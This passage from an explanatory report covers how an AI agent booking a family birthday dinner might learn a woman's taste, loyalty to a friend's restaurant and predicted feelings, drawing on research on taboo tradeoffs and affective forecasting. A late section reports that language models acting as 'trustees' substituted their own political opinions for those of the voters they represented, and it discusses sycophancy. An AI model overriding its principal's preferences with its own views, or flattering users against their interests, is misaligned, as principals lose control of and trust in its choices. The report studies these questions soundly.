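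Relatives are only slightly better guides to a person's taste than strangers. Averaged across the three kinds of image, the correlation between ratings was 0.64 for identical twins and 0.54 for unrelated people. If taste in dining rooms works the same way, the agent would learn only a little more about the woman's taste from her brother than from another diner.

An average rating can also hide how much people disagree. Pombo, Igdalova and Pelli (2024), in *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment*, collected two sets of four images with average beauty ratings between 3.5 and 4 out of 7. Most people gave middling ratings to one set, which included a farm and a bookshop. Ratings of the other, which included tacos and a bull terrier, tended to cluster at the high and low ends. Likewise, everybody may find a 3.7-star restaurant acceptable, or half of its customers may love it. The agent should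 look at the spread of ratings before using the average to predict this woman's opinion.

### Searching with imperfect copies

An agent can compare thousands of restaurants while the person it acts for visits two, but it knows that person's taste only imperfectly. *Artificial Intelligence Clones* (Liang, 2025) examines when the larger search is worth the errors. Its main example is a dating service where AI copies of people meet each other, but it also applies the model to hiring, finding a therapist and buying a house.

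Each person is a point with *k* coordinates, one for each attribute, such as sense of humour or punctuality. The person searching is at the centre of a ball with a radius of 1, and everyone else is at a random point inside it. She wants the person closest to her. If she meets *m* people, she sees exactly where each of them is and picks the closest. If she uses the service, it compares AI copies, where

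copy = true position + random noise.

The noise is independent and equally large on every attribute, and her own copy is noisy too. The service picks the person whose copy is closest to hers, but she cares about the true distance between them.

Adding people to the service helps only up to a point. With an infinite pool, the service could find a copy that matched hers exactly, but the real person would still be some distance away. Meeting more people has no such limit, so enough meetings will always beat the service. Even with one attribute and a small amount of noise, though, she would need to meet 17 people to do better than it.

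With enough attributes, she needs to meet only two people. In a ball with many dimensions, nearly all the space is close to the surface. With 150 attributes, only 22% of people are within 0.99 of the centre, so close matches are extremely rare. The noise adds up across attributes, but nobody's true distance can exceed 1. Two copies then match mainly because their errors happen to cancel, so a match gives the service very little information about the people behind them.

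The expected distances are

one random person: k/(k + 1)

better of two people: k/(k + 1) − k/((2k + 1)(k + 1)).

As *k* grows, the advantage of meeting a second person shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*k*. Liang proves that the service's advantage over one random person shrinks faster, even with an infinite pool, so meeting a second person eventually becomes better than using the service. In her simulation with 10,000 copies, it became better at about 150 attributes.

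Meeting two people wins by very little, however. With 150 attributes, the formulas give an expected distance of 0.993 for one random person and 0.990 for the better of two. The theorem shows that a search through noisy copies can become nearly worthless, but meeting two people isn't much use under the same conditions either.

The result also depends on how many attributes matter. If a few attributes decide the match, or if a few predict most of the others, the problem has few dimensions and a large search is valuable again. Collaborative filtering relies on this simplification. Liang points to research on couples suggesting that compatibility can't be simplified in this way. It is an open question whether taste in restaurants can be. *Aesthetic experience models human learning* describes aesthetic preference as having many dimensions, since a listener may enjoy a piece of music for its tempo,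 its harmony, the player's skill or the sadness it evokes.

More accurate copies would also help, because for any fixed number of attributes, the expected distance to the service's best match falls to zero as the noise disappears. The model also assumes that all attributes count equally and that a meeting reveals a person perfectly. First dates and first dinners are less reliable, which would weaken the case for meeting in person.

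An agent could combine the two by drawing up a shortlist for the woman to visit. Liang conjectures that the shortlist would hardly help with very many attributes, because it would be close to random. With few attributes, it should help a good deal.

She also shows that the service favours people it has more data about. When two groups are equally compatible on average but one has more accurate copies, the service is more likely to choose members of that group, and almost certain to when there are many attributes. A restaurant with hundreds of photographs could have the same advantage over the friend's plain room, which perhaps nobody has photographed.

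### Trying before choosing

An agent learning the woman's taste should therefore rely mainly on her reactions to real examples. She may need to see some before she knows what feel she wants in a room. The agent could use other people's ratings to choose half a dozen varied dining rooms, show her photographs of them, and record which ones she likes before asking anything else. It should not show her its predicted scores, because seeing a prediction can shift her own rating.

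The agent would learn more from a small trial. The woman could have lunch at the stranger's restaurant before she takes eleven other people there. If cancellation is free, the agent could hold both tables in the meantime. One lunch may not be typical, but she would hear the room and taste the food. No experiment described here tests this whole procedure, and a trial lunch takes time and money that she may not want to spend. A trial makes most sense when the choice is expensive or hard to undo.

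Reactions can also mislead an agent. In *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, people rated faces more highly after choosing them as the ones they preferred, even though the choice was arbitrary. If the woman praises a restaurant she just picked from the agent's list, some of her enthusiasm may come from having picked it.

Her taste may also change. If she used to like lively rooms but now prefers quiet ones, ten years of ratings will keep biasing the agent's predictions towards lively ones. The agent can give recent ratings more weight, but its predictions will then depend mostly on fewer ratings, and it will mistake more random variation for a change in taste.

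Novelty is a different problem, because a system that recommends whatever scores highest will keep offering her what she already likes. It may never suggest a Georgian restaurant and so never find out that she would love one. The agent can include something unfamiliar from time to time, preferably for an ordinary lunch. But whether she wants a change may depend on where she ate last week or whether her father is tired of the usual places, so the agent should ask her.

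## Loyalty and other ties people refuse to price

An agent can learn about the woman's taste from photographs of dining rooms, but not how much her friend matters to her. It could ask how much money would make her drop his restaurant. If she says "$840", the agent can use that number. But she may refuse to answer, or say "a million dollars", and the agent then has to work out what she meant.

Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin (2007) point out in *What's bad is easy* that people refuse such questions for different reasons. Some have a deep conviction that should be respected, while others find the question confusing and might welcome help. In the researchers' first experiment, 248 people judged plans such as a car company's decision not to recall unsafe cars because the repairs would cost too much. They then asked anyone who disliked a plan or was undecided for the smallest payment or saving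 that would win their approval. The researchers concluded that the answers were better understood as a measure of attitude than as an economic valuation. So if the woman answers "a million dollars", she may mean only that she strongly objects to the idea.

Such sums also vary a great deal. In *The Limits of Fungibility*, McGraw, Tetlock and Kristel (2003) found that people treated an offer for a possession as routine if they had acquired it through an ordinary market transaction. If the object came from a relationship not based on buying and selling, the offer distressed them and they named erratically high prices.

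### Values protected from tradeoffs

A *protected value* is one that a person says must not be traded for any amount of something else. Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, proposed that these values express absolute rules about actions that apply whatever the consequences. Someone with a protected value for forests follows the rule "don't destroy forests", which is different from wanting as much forest as possible to survive.

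If that is right, people with protected values should be insensitive to quantity, because destroying a small forest breaks the rule just as destroying a large one does. They should also care who acts. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), Baron and Leshner give the example of people who say they shouldn't buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if buying them would change neither the share price nor anyone else's behaviour. The woman might likewise feel worse about choosing another restaurant herself than about her brother choosing it.

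Baron and Spranca also expected people to feel morally obliged to follow the rule, to get angry when someone proposes a tradeoff, and to deny that a tradeoff is necessary. The woman might insist that her friend will come down on his price. In five studies, each of these properties was associated with resistance to tradeoffs.

Taken literally, a protected value has infinite weight, which makes the arithmetic of decision analysis unusable. If loyalty to her friend has infinite swing weight, the price, the room and her father's hearing have no effect on the choice. If she also has an absolute rule against putting her father through a noisy evening, and her friend's restaurant is noisy, the scores can't determine which restaurant to choose.

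Protected values may have the advantage of being hard to manipulate by rewording a question. In *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, people with strong protected values about the environment made the same choices whether the researchers described the outcomes positively or negatively. People with few protected values were easily swayed by the description.

### When considering an offer counts against a person

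Fiske and Tetlock (1997), in *Taboo Trade-offs*, attribute the anger to the kind of relationship involved. They argue that people organise relationships using four models. In *communal sharing*, people give what others need and keep no accounts. In *authority ranking*, rank decides who gets what. In *equality matching*, people take turns and return favours in kind. In *market pricing*, they compare things by price or some other ratio. A tradeoff becomes taboo when someone applies one model where another belongs, and putting a market price on a communal relationship tends to offend most. A mother would be hurt if her child asked for the bill after Thanksgiving dinner, while a restaurant owner would object if the same person left without paying.

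The woman's friend is in both positions. Neither of them will mind when he bills her for the birthday dinner, because she is paying for food, but the agent's question puts a price on their friendship.

Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) measured how strongly people react to taboo tradeoffs in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*. They recruited 127 students from political groups and asked them about ordinary purchases, such as a house, and about trade in votes, body organs and the right to adopt orphans. Outrage averaged 2.68 for the ordinary purchases and 4.48 for the taboo ones, on a scale from 1 to 7. Libertarians barely objected to either, so an agent can't assume that everyone finds the same questions offensive.

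The questions also made some students more willing to act. Liberals and conservatives rated their willingness to campaign against a fictitious proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Those who had already judged the taboo trades averaged about 5.6 out of 7, compared with about 4.4 for those who hadn't. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that thinking about the trades made people feel tainted and want to make amends, though the list may also have made the threat seem more real. Either way, asking the woman for a price could make her more determined to book her friend's restaurant.

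In a second experiment, 228 people read about a hospital director who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on equipment and doctors' salaries. Some read that he found the decision easy and made it quickly, and others that he found it very difficult and thought about it for a long time. Their outrage at him depended on both his choice and how he reached it:

| What the director did | Easy, quick decision | Difficult, slow decision |
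|---|---|---|
| Saved the boy | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Spent the money on the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |

A director who saved the boy still provoked more outrage if he had struggled over the decision. When he instead had one liver for two dying boys, people approved of a long struggle. Their outrage averaged 3.18 when he struggled and 4.37 when he decided quickly.

The experiment varied difficulty and time together, so people may have objected more to his finding the choice hard than to the time he took. A child's life also matters far more than a restaurant booking. Still, the woman's friend might be hurt to learn that she spent a week weighing him against $600, even if she booked his restaurant in the end. An agent that asks her for a price and saves the conversation creates a record of that weighing.

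### Why a price might misdescribe a friendship

The philosopher Joseph Raz argues that people can be right to refuse to compare a relationship with money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives his example of someone offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant at the offer. Raz thinks the indignation expresses something about marriage itself, because a "belief in incommensurability is itself a qualification for having certain relations".

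According to this argument, part of being someone's friend is not treating the friendship as something to exchange for money. So if the woman names a price for her friendship with him, either the price misreports her attitude or her attitude isn't friendship.

Raz holds that neither companionship nor money is better than the other, and that they aren't equally good. If companionship were always worth more, anyone who gave it up for money would be acting against reason, and he denies that they are. On this view, an infinite weight misdescribes the woman's preference just as $840 does. No utility function can represent it, because if two numbers aren't equal, one must be larger.

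Ruth Chang, another philosopher, objects that this makes incommensurability depend on social conventions, such as what a particular society thinks marriage or friendship involves. That may be a serious problem for a general theory of value, but it matters less for an agent working for one woman who lives by those conventions.

Another difficulty is that people can easily compare very different things when one is a good example of its kind and the other a poor one. Chang makes this point about careers, where a successful life in music is clearly better than a dreadful one in law. Similarly, the woman could say that she would pay $1 extra to eat at her friend's but not $50,000. Her comparison may fail only at prices in between, where the agent most needs her help.

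She and her friend will presumably still be friends if she holds the party elsewhere, so the booking also doesn't put the friendship itself up for sale. Raz's argument is strong against asking how much money she would take to end the friendship, but weaker against asking how much she would pay to eat at her friend's restaurant on one particular night. The phrase "drop your friend's restaurant" makes it easy to confuse the two questions.

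The agent could avoid money by asking what she owes him. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson imagines someone who can save their dying mother only by giving up a friendship. She argues that ordinary moral thinking would consider what the person owes to each, without comparing their overall value. The agent could likewise ask, "Would he expect you to hold it there?", and the woman can probably answer without feeling that she has put a price on him. Chang replies that people sometimes do have to compare, and the agent will have to if the answer is yes and the price is very high.

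### The tradeoffs people make anyway

An economist might say that the woman already trades her friend against money and time. She has surely stayed at home because she was tired, or bought a coat with money that would have paid for several dinners at his restaurant. Fiske and Tetlock agree that people constantly make such choices, but add that people mostly make them by routine, without comparing the alternatives, and that making the comparison explicit can damage the relationship. They consider it a mistake to infer from these choices that people maximise a single utility.

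Baron and Leshner tested whether people mean it when they call a value absolute. In their first experiment, 50 students considered 13 actions, such as cutting down an old-growth forest, and called 57% of them unacceptable however great the benefits. The students then tried to think of a benefit that would justify each one. They succeeded for about half of the actions they had ruled out, but withdrew only about 10% of their absolute answers.

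Making the harm unlikely had a much larger effect. In another experiment, 49 people acted as regulators deciding whether to approve a genetically modified wheat, which might cause harms such as fatal allergic reactions or the extinction of a wild plant. Sometimes they said they could accept the wheat only if it caused no harm, or that they could not accept it even then. Yet in 43% of those cases they approved it when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was 1 in 10 million. Approval fell to 7.5% when the chance of harm was 1 in 10.

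People who had called a value absolute were also more willing to accept one instance of harm than 125, and the number mattered about as much as it did for values they had not called absolute. This counts against the idea that protected values, which Baron and Leshner call "strong opinions, weakly held", are insensitive to quantity.

That seems fair for the wheat, though some participants may have treated a chance of 1 in 10 million as zero. It is less fair to the students who kept about 90% of their absolute answers after being challenged. All of these choices were hypothetical, and the researchers say their results don't predict behaviour. People who accept a trade-off involving a distant forest may still refuse one involving a friend.

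The form of the question also affects whether people will trade off a protected value. Poliquin, in *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making*, asked 76 people about actions such as dumping factory waste in a river. When they had to accept or reject particular tradeoffs, they accepted one for 17% of their protected values. When they had to name an amount that would justify the action, they named one for only 3%. Poliquin suggests that the second task reminded people of their principles, because its instructions told them how to answer "never". People with protected values who did name amounts failed to adjust them properly to the size of the loss. If an agent presses the woman until she gives a figure, it may therefore learn very little from that figure.

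Baron and Leshner suggest measuring tradeoffs on small amounts and extrapolating to larger ones. The agent could find out whether she would skip her friend's restaurant to save $15 on a weekday lunch. But it could not reliably scale up her answer to her father's seventieth birthday party, because she could reasonably save the $15 at lunch and still insist on her friend's restaurant for the party.

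But refusing to compare can cost people money. In *The price of not putting a price on love*, McGraw, Davis and colleagues studied purchases for weddings and funerals. When an item symbolised love, people chose more expensive options over equally appealing cheaper ones, searched less for low prices and were less willing to negotiate. An agent could help by comparing florists or cake makers so that the woman doesn't have to. It should be much more careful about haggling with her friend, who would know it was acting for her.

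### Four ways to represent loyalty

Even if the woman never names a price, the agent needs a rule for what to book. Suppose the stranger charges $1,200 for the party. She would happily pay $600 extra ($1,800 in total) to hold it at her friend's restaurant, but not $6,000 extra ($7,200 in total) for one evening.

| Rule | $600 extra | $6,000 extra |
|---|---|---|
| Weight worth $1 million | Friend's | Friend's |
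| Weight worth $2,000 | Friend's | Stranger's |
| Lexical priority for the friend | Friend's | Friend's |
| Friend's if the bill is at most $3,000 | Friend's | Stranger's |
| Ask before booking anywhere else | Ask her | Ask her |

With a *large weight*, the agent books the friend's restaurant whenever the friend and the memory are worth more than the price difference, after allowing for the rooms. If the weight is worth $1 million, the agent takes her refusal literally and overspends by thousands. A weight worth $2,000 gives the right answer both times, but it is the kind of figure she refused to provide. The weight also lets anything else she values make up for the friend, so the agent will move the party if the stranger offers enough free champagne.

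A *lexical priority* works like alphabetical order. The agent compares the restaurants on friendship first and uses price only to break ties. The philosopher James Griffin calls this "trumping", where any amount of one value beats any amount of another. No amount of champagne can then move the party, but the agent will pay an extra $6,000, or $60,000, to keep it there. It will also pay any sum to avoid the slightest risk to the friendship, so it would have to use a more expensive florist if the cheaper one had a one-in-a-million chance of offending her friend. Baron and Leshner's participants didn't treat their own absolute values that way.

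A *constraint with a threshold* gives the friend priority only up to a limit. It resembles Griffin's weaker idea of "discontinuity", in which, once a person has enough of one value, another value outranks any more of it. The agent books the friend's restaurant if the bill is at most $3,000. The agent can set this limit by asking her the most she can spend on the party, which is an ordinary budget question and shouldn't offend her.

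When the stranger charges $1,200, this rule makes the same choices as a weight worth $1,800, so the woman has in effect named a price without being asked for one. The two rules would differ if the stranger offered a better room. The most that the weighted agent would pay for the friend would fall, but the $3,000 limit would not change. The limit also creates an odd jump, because the agent pays $1,800 extra without comment when the friend charges $3,000 but chooses the stranger when the friend charges $3,001.

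The last option is a *list of acts* that the agent must not perform, or must ask her about first. One entry might be "never book a family celebration away from my friend's place without asking me". Such a list fits Baron and Spranca's theory that protected values are rules about actions, and she can write it without thinking about money. But an agent that otherwise looks for the best value will interrupt her over $600 that she would have happily paid. It also has to decide whether lunch for five counts as a family celebration, and what to do if she doesn't reply before the restaurant gives the table away.

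The limit and the list work better together. The agent can book the friend's restaurant when the bill is within her budget and ask her when it isn't, but it should never move the party without telling her. If the quote is $7,200, the agent could tell her it is over her limit and ask whether she wants to speak to her friend, who might offer a shorter menu, before it looks elsewhere. People who deny that a tradeoff is necessary are sometimes right, so the agent should check whether it is before making her choose.

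Even so, a limit set for one party may be wrong for the next, because what she would pay for her friend's sake changes with circumstances.

### What depends on who acts

All four rules compare where the party takes place and what it costs. Loyalty also depends on the history between the woman and her friend. Two restaurants could offer identical food, rooms and prices, and she would still owe something only to the man who looked after her family on her mother's last birthday.

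Some of what friends owe each other is reciprocal, but it has no common currency. Fiske and Tetlock imagine someone about to move away from a neighbour. The person moving owes the neighbour three rides to work, the neighbour owes two evenings of babysitting, and the person moving has hosted dinner twice while the neighbour has hosted once. Fiske and Tetlock say there is no accepted answer to whether a big bouquet of flowers would settle things, or who should give it to whom. An agent could easily calculate an answer by pricing the rides and the babysitting, but it would be misunderstanding the relationship.

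In a communal friendship, even keeping count is a bad sign. The woman probably doesn't know how much she has spent at her friend's restaurant or how often he has visited her, but an agent that learns from her history may know both. The agent can use that record to recognise that he matters to her, but if it tells her that she has spent $2,300 at his restaurant this year and that he has visited her twice, it encourages her to start a count she had chosen not to keep.

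Who performs the act also matters. The dinner is the same whether the woman or her agent books it, but if she calls herself, her friend can hear that she wanted the party to be at his place. A gift or an apology may lose more value when an agent handles it, because part of its value lies in the attention the giver put into it.

How much it loses may depend on how well the gift turns out. *Exaggerated, mispredicted, and misplaced* (2012) starts from the prediction that a giver's thoughtfulness increases appreciation only when something prompts the recipient to think about it, such as a bad gift from a friend. If so, her friend might enjoy a good bottle of wine just as much whether she or her agent picked it. A bad bottle would prompt the friend to consider how much thought she had put into it, and the friend would appreciate it less if the agent had made the choice.

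Delegation can also give her a way to avoid responsibility. Fiske and Tetlock list passing the buck among the tactics decision-makers use to escape blame for taboo tradeoffs, and "my assistant booked it" would be an easy excuse. Her friend might not accept it, since the agent was acting for her. She might not accept it either, if her rule is about what she herself does to her friends.

The agent can still find out when her friend is free, compare menus, pay the deposit and remind her that she hasn't thanked him. She should choose the gift and write the apology herself if she wants them to come from her. If the party is going to the stranger's restaurant, the agent should tell her before it confirms the table, so that she can tell her friend herself.

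## Emotion before and after a choice

If the woman tells her agent to book her friend's restaurant, emotion may have shaped that instruction in three ways. She may predict that her father will be delighted when he sees the room. She may have answered the agent's questions in a bad mood after a miserable day at work. Or she may find it so painful to weigh a friend against $600 that she picks whichever option lets her stop deciding soonest. Her prediction is a reason for the booking, though it may be wrong. The bad mood will probably have passed by the night of the party, and the pain of deciding is weak evidence of which dinner she would rather attend.

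### Predicting how an evening will feel

Psychologists call the prediction of one's own feelings *affective forecasting*. People are usually right about whether they will like something. *Do We Know What We Enjoy?* gives the example that most people can tell in advance whether they will find sushi pleasant or disgusting. Researchers disagree about how well people predict the strength of a feeling. Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson argue that people overestimate how strongly and for how long events will affect them. They call this the *impact bias*.

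In an early example, 194 University of Texas students who had never been through a breakup predicted how happy they would be two months after one. Their predictions averaged 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 7. The 36 students who had been through a breakup in the past two months reported an average happiness of 5.4, about the same as the first group's current happiness. The comparison was between different people, and some of the 36 had presumably wanted the breakup.

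One explanation is *focalism*, in which people imagine an event and forget everything else that will be happening at the time. The woman may picture a disappointing party but not the ordinary week that follows it.

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, accept that people overestimate how strongly events will affect their feelings, but argue that the usual experiment exaggerates the error. Researchers ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general". Later, the researchers ask the same people how happy they are in general, without mentioning the event. People may take the first question to mean how they will feel when they think about the event.

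To test this, Levine and colleagues had 394 students predict how happy they would be, from 1 to 9, if Barack Obama won the 2008 US election. Supporters of his opponent, John McCain, predicted about 3. When the researchers later asked about happiness in general, both camps had predicted feelings that were too extreme. When they asked specifically how students felt about Obama's victory, McCain's supporters had predicted their feelings accurately, and Obama's supporters were slightly happier than they had predicted.

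Predictions correlated with later feelings at 0.89 for the question about the victory and 0.30 for the general question. The 0.89 correlation is less impressive than it looks, because anyone who knew which candidate a student supported could have guessed fairly well.

Levine and colleagues also combined the results of 84 studies. The overestimates below are in standard deviations, where 0.8 is conventionally large.

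| Question about the actual feeling | Average overestimate |
|---|---|
| In general, after a delay | 0.80 |
| About the event, after a delay | 0.37 |
| In general, immediately | 0.16 |
| About the event, immediately | −0.01 |

Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that this analysis left out contrary studies and misclassified others. They calculated that people overestimated even their immediate feelings about an event, by 0.35 or 0.50 depending on the studies included.

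Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, answered with a new experiment. People predicted how bad they would feel after reading an article about a child's death, and averaged 4.9 out of 9. Others who read the article averaged 4.3 immediately afterwards, 3.4 after two questions about how well written and absorbing it was, and 2.9 after a two-minute neutral video. The predictions were higher than the immediate ratings, but the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. The feeling also faded so quickly that the result depends heavily on when researchers measure the feeling.

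The woman may therefore be fairly good at predicting how she will feel when she walks into the room where the family held her mother's last birthday. She is more likely to be wrong if she thinks a poor choice will spoil the following month. The agent can ask about the two feelings separately. Students who predicted how they would feel about an exam grade before predicting how they would feel in general gave less extreme answers to the general question than students who were asked only that question.

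Accurate forecasts may also lead to better choices. In *Using emotion to guide decisions*, medical students who more accurately predicted how strongly they would feel were more satisfied with their hospital training programmes several months later. This is a correlation, and people who predict well may differ in other ways.

### Answering while hungry

Moods and bodily states affect forecasts too. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) describes *projection bias* as the tendency to exaggerate how closely future tastes will resemble current ones. The economist George Loewenstein, who helped develop the idea, also writes about an *empathy gap* between calm and aroused states. A calm person finds it hard to imagine acting on anger, craving or fear, and a person feeling one of these strongly finds it hard to imagine being calm.

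In a 1998 experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, office workers in Amsterdam chose a snack to receive a week later. Some would get it late in the afternoon, when they would probably be hungry. In this group, 78% of those who were hungry when they chose picked an unhealthy snack, compared with 56% of those who had recently eaten. Among workers who would get the snack just after lunch, the figures were 42% and 26%. People allowed for how hungry they would be, but their current hunger also affected the choice.

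If the woman plans the party while hungry, she may care too much about the food. If she plans it calmly at her desk, she may underestimate how strongly the room will affect her.

### Tradeoffs that hurt

Mary Frances Luce, James Payne and James Bettman studied the distress caused by the choice itself. In a 1997 experiment, people chose which of several children a charity would support. Some participants learned that the children they passed over would probably get no other help. These participants worked harder on the decision but also tended to compare the children on one attribute at a time, which let them avoid directly weighing one child's need against another's.

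In related experiments on buying cars, Luce found that people facing more upsetting tradeoffs more often avoided them, for example by keeping the current option or continuing to search. Those who did so felt less bad afterward.

When the woman says "just book the usual place", she may be expressing relief more than loyalty. If the agent has already tentatively booked the stranger's restaurant, the same wish to stop deciding could lead her to leave that booking alone. She may think the comparison is proper and still hate making it, which is different from refusing on principle to put a price on a friendship. The agent could ask which booking she would be glad to find already made. This question asks about the result separately from the work of choosing it, though no experiment here tests it.

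Feelings can also distort a tradeoff by making people less sensitive to quantity. Christopher Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich (2004) asked people how much they would donate to save either one panda or four. People offered considerably more for four when dots represented the pandas, but about the same for either number when they saw photographs. Hsee and Rottenstreich suggest that people who value something by feeling respond mostly to its presence, while people who value it by calculation respond more to its quantity.

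If the agent shows the woman a photograph of her mother at the friend's restaurant, she might therefore offer as much extra for a quick drink there as for a whole evening. Her attachment is real in both cases, but the amount she offers would be a poor guide to what she would pay for either.

### What people choose and what they expect to enjoy

Even a perfect forecast of her feelings wouldn't be enough to decide the booking, because people don't always choose what they think will make them happiest. In *Do People Seek to Maximize Happiness?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2010) gave hypothetical choices to 2,699 people: patients in a Denver waiting room, a national telephone sample and Cornell students. In one example, one job paid $80,000 and allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night, while the other paid $140,000 and allowed six. Most participants said both which option they would choose and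 which would make them happier or more satisfied with life.

The two answers agreed 83% of the time. In the Denver group that answered both questions about the jobs, 12% expected to be happier with more sleep but would take the better-paid job, while only 1% did the opposite. In all seven scenarios that offered money, people whose answers conflicted usually chose the money over the option they expected to make them happier. One of these scenarios asked students whether they would fly home for Thanksgiving or save the fare. As a check, the researchers also offered students an apple or an orange, and only 5% of the answers conflicted.

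Benjamin and colleagues also had the students compare the options on 11 other aspects of life. A sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status best explained the choices after allowing for expected happiness. But expected happiness mattered far more than any of them. It explained 38% of the variation in choices by itself, and adding the other 11 aspects raised this only to 41%.

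Those averages understate the problem for a birthday dinner, because expected happiness and choice agreed least often in scenarios modelled on decisions that students had called important.

Asking both questions together may have affected the answers. When different students answered each one, 66% would take the better-paid job and 46% thought it would make them happier, so the gap between choice and predicted happiness remained. In several other scenarios, it disappeared or reversed. Benjamin and colleagues measured only predicted happiness in imaginary choices, so the study doesn't show how people would have felt.

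Still, the woman could expect a slightly nicer evening at the stranger's restaurant but choose her friend's because of what it would mean to her family. An agent that maximised her enjoyment would overrule a choice she made with full knowledge. It would do better to ask which dinner would leave her more satisfied, all things considered. In the Denver group, answers about life satisfaction conflicted with choices 11% of the time, compared with 17% for two questions about happiness.

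### Ways to ask about feelings

An agent can ask the woman about the booking twice, perhaps once after a relaxed lunch and once after a long day. If her answer changes but the facts haven't, a passing state probably explains part of the change. The snack experiment supports asking twice, but it doesn't show which answer the agent should follow if the two conflict. For a dinner, it should probably follow the answer she gives when she feels much as she will on the night.

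After the party, the agent can ask how it went. In *experience sampling*, researchers contact people repeatedly in daily life and ask how they feel at that moment, which avoids relying on memory. But these reports can miss feelings that matter. Levine and colleagues describe a study in which people kept electronic diaries for several days a few months before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and again a few months after. Their everyday emotions had not changed, yet they reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger when researchers asked about the attacks.

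The agent should therefore wait until the guests have gone home, then ask the woman both how she is feeling and how she feels about having held the party there. The agent won't learn much from one answer, but her answers after a dozen ordinary dinners could show which kinds she tends to overrate beforehand.

A third approach replaces neutral ratings with stories. *In Search of Value Literacy* (Satterfield, 2001) argues that direct, unemotional questions leave people unable to express why nature matters to them. Satterfield gave each of 175 people one of several writing tasks. Some wrote a story about a person in a photograph of an old forest or of a logged hillside. Others responded to an emotional story about logging, or settled a dispute over a rare pine that could treat cancer. She counted how many of 25 kinds of value each person mentioned.

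People who saw the old forest mentioned 3.2 values on average, compared with 2.1 for the logged hillside and 2.0 for the pine dispute. The task also influenced which values people mentioned. Of the 35 who saw the logged hillside, 13 mentioned ecological sustainability, compared with one of the 32 who saw the old forest. Economic value and jobs together made up only about 5% of all mentions.

A story is therefore no more neutral than a rating. Satterfield also had no group that answered ordinary survey questions, so her results don't show that stories bring out more values than ratings do. A separate experiment by Satterfield, Slovic and Gregory tested stories as a way of presenting information. According to OnFiction's *narrative and understanding* (2014), the story format didn't determine how important people found each value, but people who read the story used the information about values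 better.

The agent could ask the woman to describe the evening she hopes for from start to finish, and then one that goes wrong. She might mention the photograph on her friend's wall, or her father straining to hear a toast. Satterfield acknowledges that descriptions don't show how people would trade one value for another, so the agent would still need to ask about money and rooms.

Software can also try to infer emotion from someone's wording or tone of voice. Developers commonly test it against labels that other people gave to the same text or recording, and some of the recordings are of actors. A high score means the software agrees with these labelers, who may be wrong about what the writer or speaker felt. There is little evidence that such labels help an agent make choices its principal would want.

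Even a correct emotion label would not identify the cause. If the woman's voice shakes when she hears the $1,800 price, she may dread the bill, miss her mother or be worn out. The agent could reasonably respond by asking again the next day, but the shaking voice would not justify adding $200 to the value it assigns to the friendship.

### Delegates and trustees

Sometimes the agent will expect a person to regret what she has asked for. Political theorists have long debated a similar problem with elected representatives. A *delegate* does what the voters would do, while a *trustee* acts on his or her own judgment of the voters' interests. A delegated agent, as this report has used the term, could play either role. Edmund Burke defended the trustee role in 1774, when he told the electors of Bristol that a representative owes them "not his industry only, but his judgment".

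Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, had four language models play both roles for 100 fictional American voters. As a delegate, the model read a voter's biography and predicted the vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well each outcome would serve the voter in the short and the long term, then combined the estimates. One version used the formula

U = α × short-term benefit + (1 − α) × long-term benefit,

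where α is the weight on the short term.

In the dinner example, a trustee might score the friend's restaurant 60 for the short term and 80 for the long term, and the stranger's 75 and 65. The stranger's restaurant wins by 73 to 64 when α, the weight on the short term, is 0.8, but the friend's wins by 76 to 67 when α is 0.2. Although the agent supplies all four scores, whoever sets α determines which restaurant is chosen.

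The scores reflected the models' own opinions. On contested policies such as immigration and the minimum wage, 63% of GPT-4o's votes as a delegate matched the position it took with no voter in mind, compared with 83% of its votes as a trustee focused on the long term. Claude Sonnet's match rate rose from 57% to 72%, and the two smaller models' rates also rose.

The change was largest for voters who disagreed with the models. Votes cast on behalf of Republican profiles matched the models' own positions 19% of the time when the models acted as delegates and 62% when they acted as trustees. For Democratic profiles, the figure fell from 92% to 86%.

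On policies where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and cutting carbon emissions, trustees usually moved closer to the experts. Fulay and colleagues see this as the main benefit of the trustee role. But the models already agreed with the experts on all of these policies, so relying more on their own opinions would also have moved them closer. The experiment therefore can't show that trustees reason better about people's interests.

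The voters were also fictional, so the scores could not be checked against real interests. Newer models may behave differently, and voting on immigration is very different from booking a restaurant. But the worry still applies. If a model tends to rank memories above money, a trustee based on it could treat the sentimental choice as being in every user's long-term interest.

The strongest argument for a trustee is that people make some mistakes predictably. A delegate that copies a hungry person's choices also copies the effect of hunger on them. Fulay and colleagues connect the delegate role with *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of the users' longer-term interests.

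The argument for having the agent act as a delegate is that the principal can compare what it did with what she asked for, but can't easily check its theory of her long-term good. Research on feelings supports the delegate role more than the trustee role. People seem to predict their feelings about a particular event fairly well, and some choices that look like mistakes about happiness reflect other things they care about.

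For the birthday dinner, the agent should normally act as the woman's delegate on what she values and use its own judgment about what to tell her. It can remind her that she left the last noisy restaurant early, then book whichever restaurant she wants. If she wants it to do more, she can say so. Fulay and colleagues also argue that an AI system should tell users when it is acting as a trustee.

### Commitments made in advance

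The woman can decide beforehand when the agent should resist her. The classic example is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The crew ignored his later orders because he had told them to, so they didn't have to work out for themselves what was good for him.

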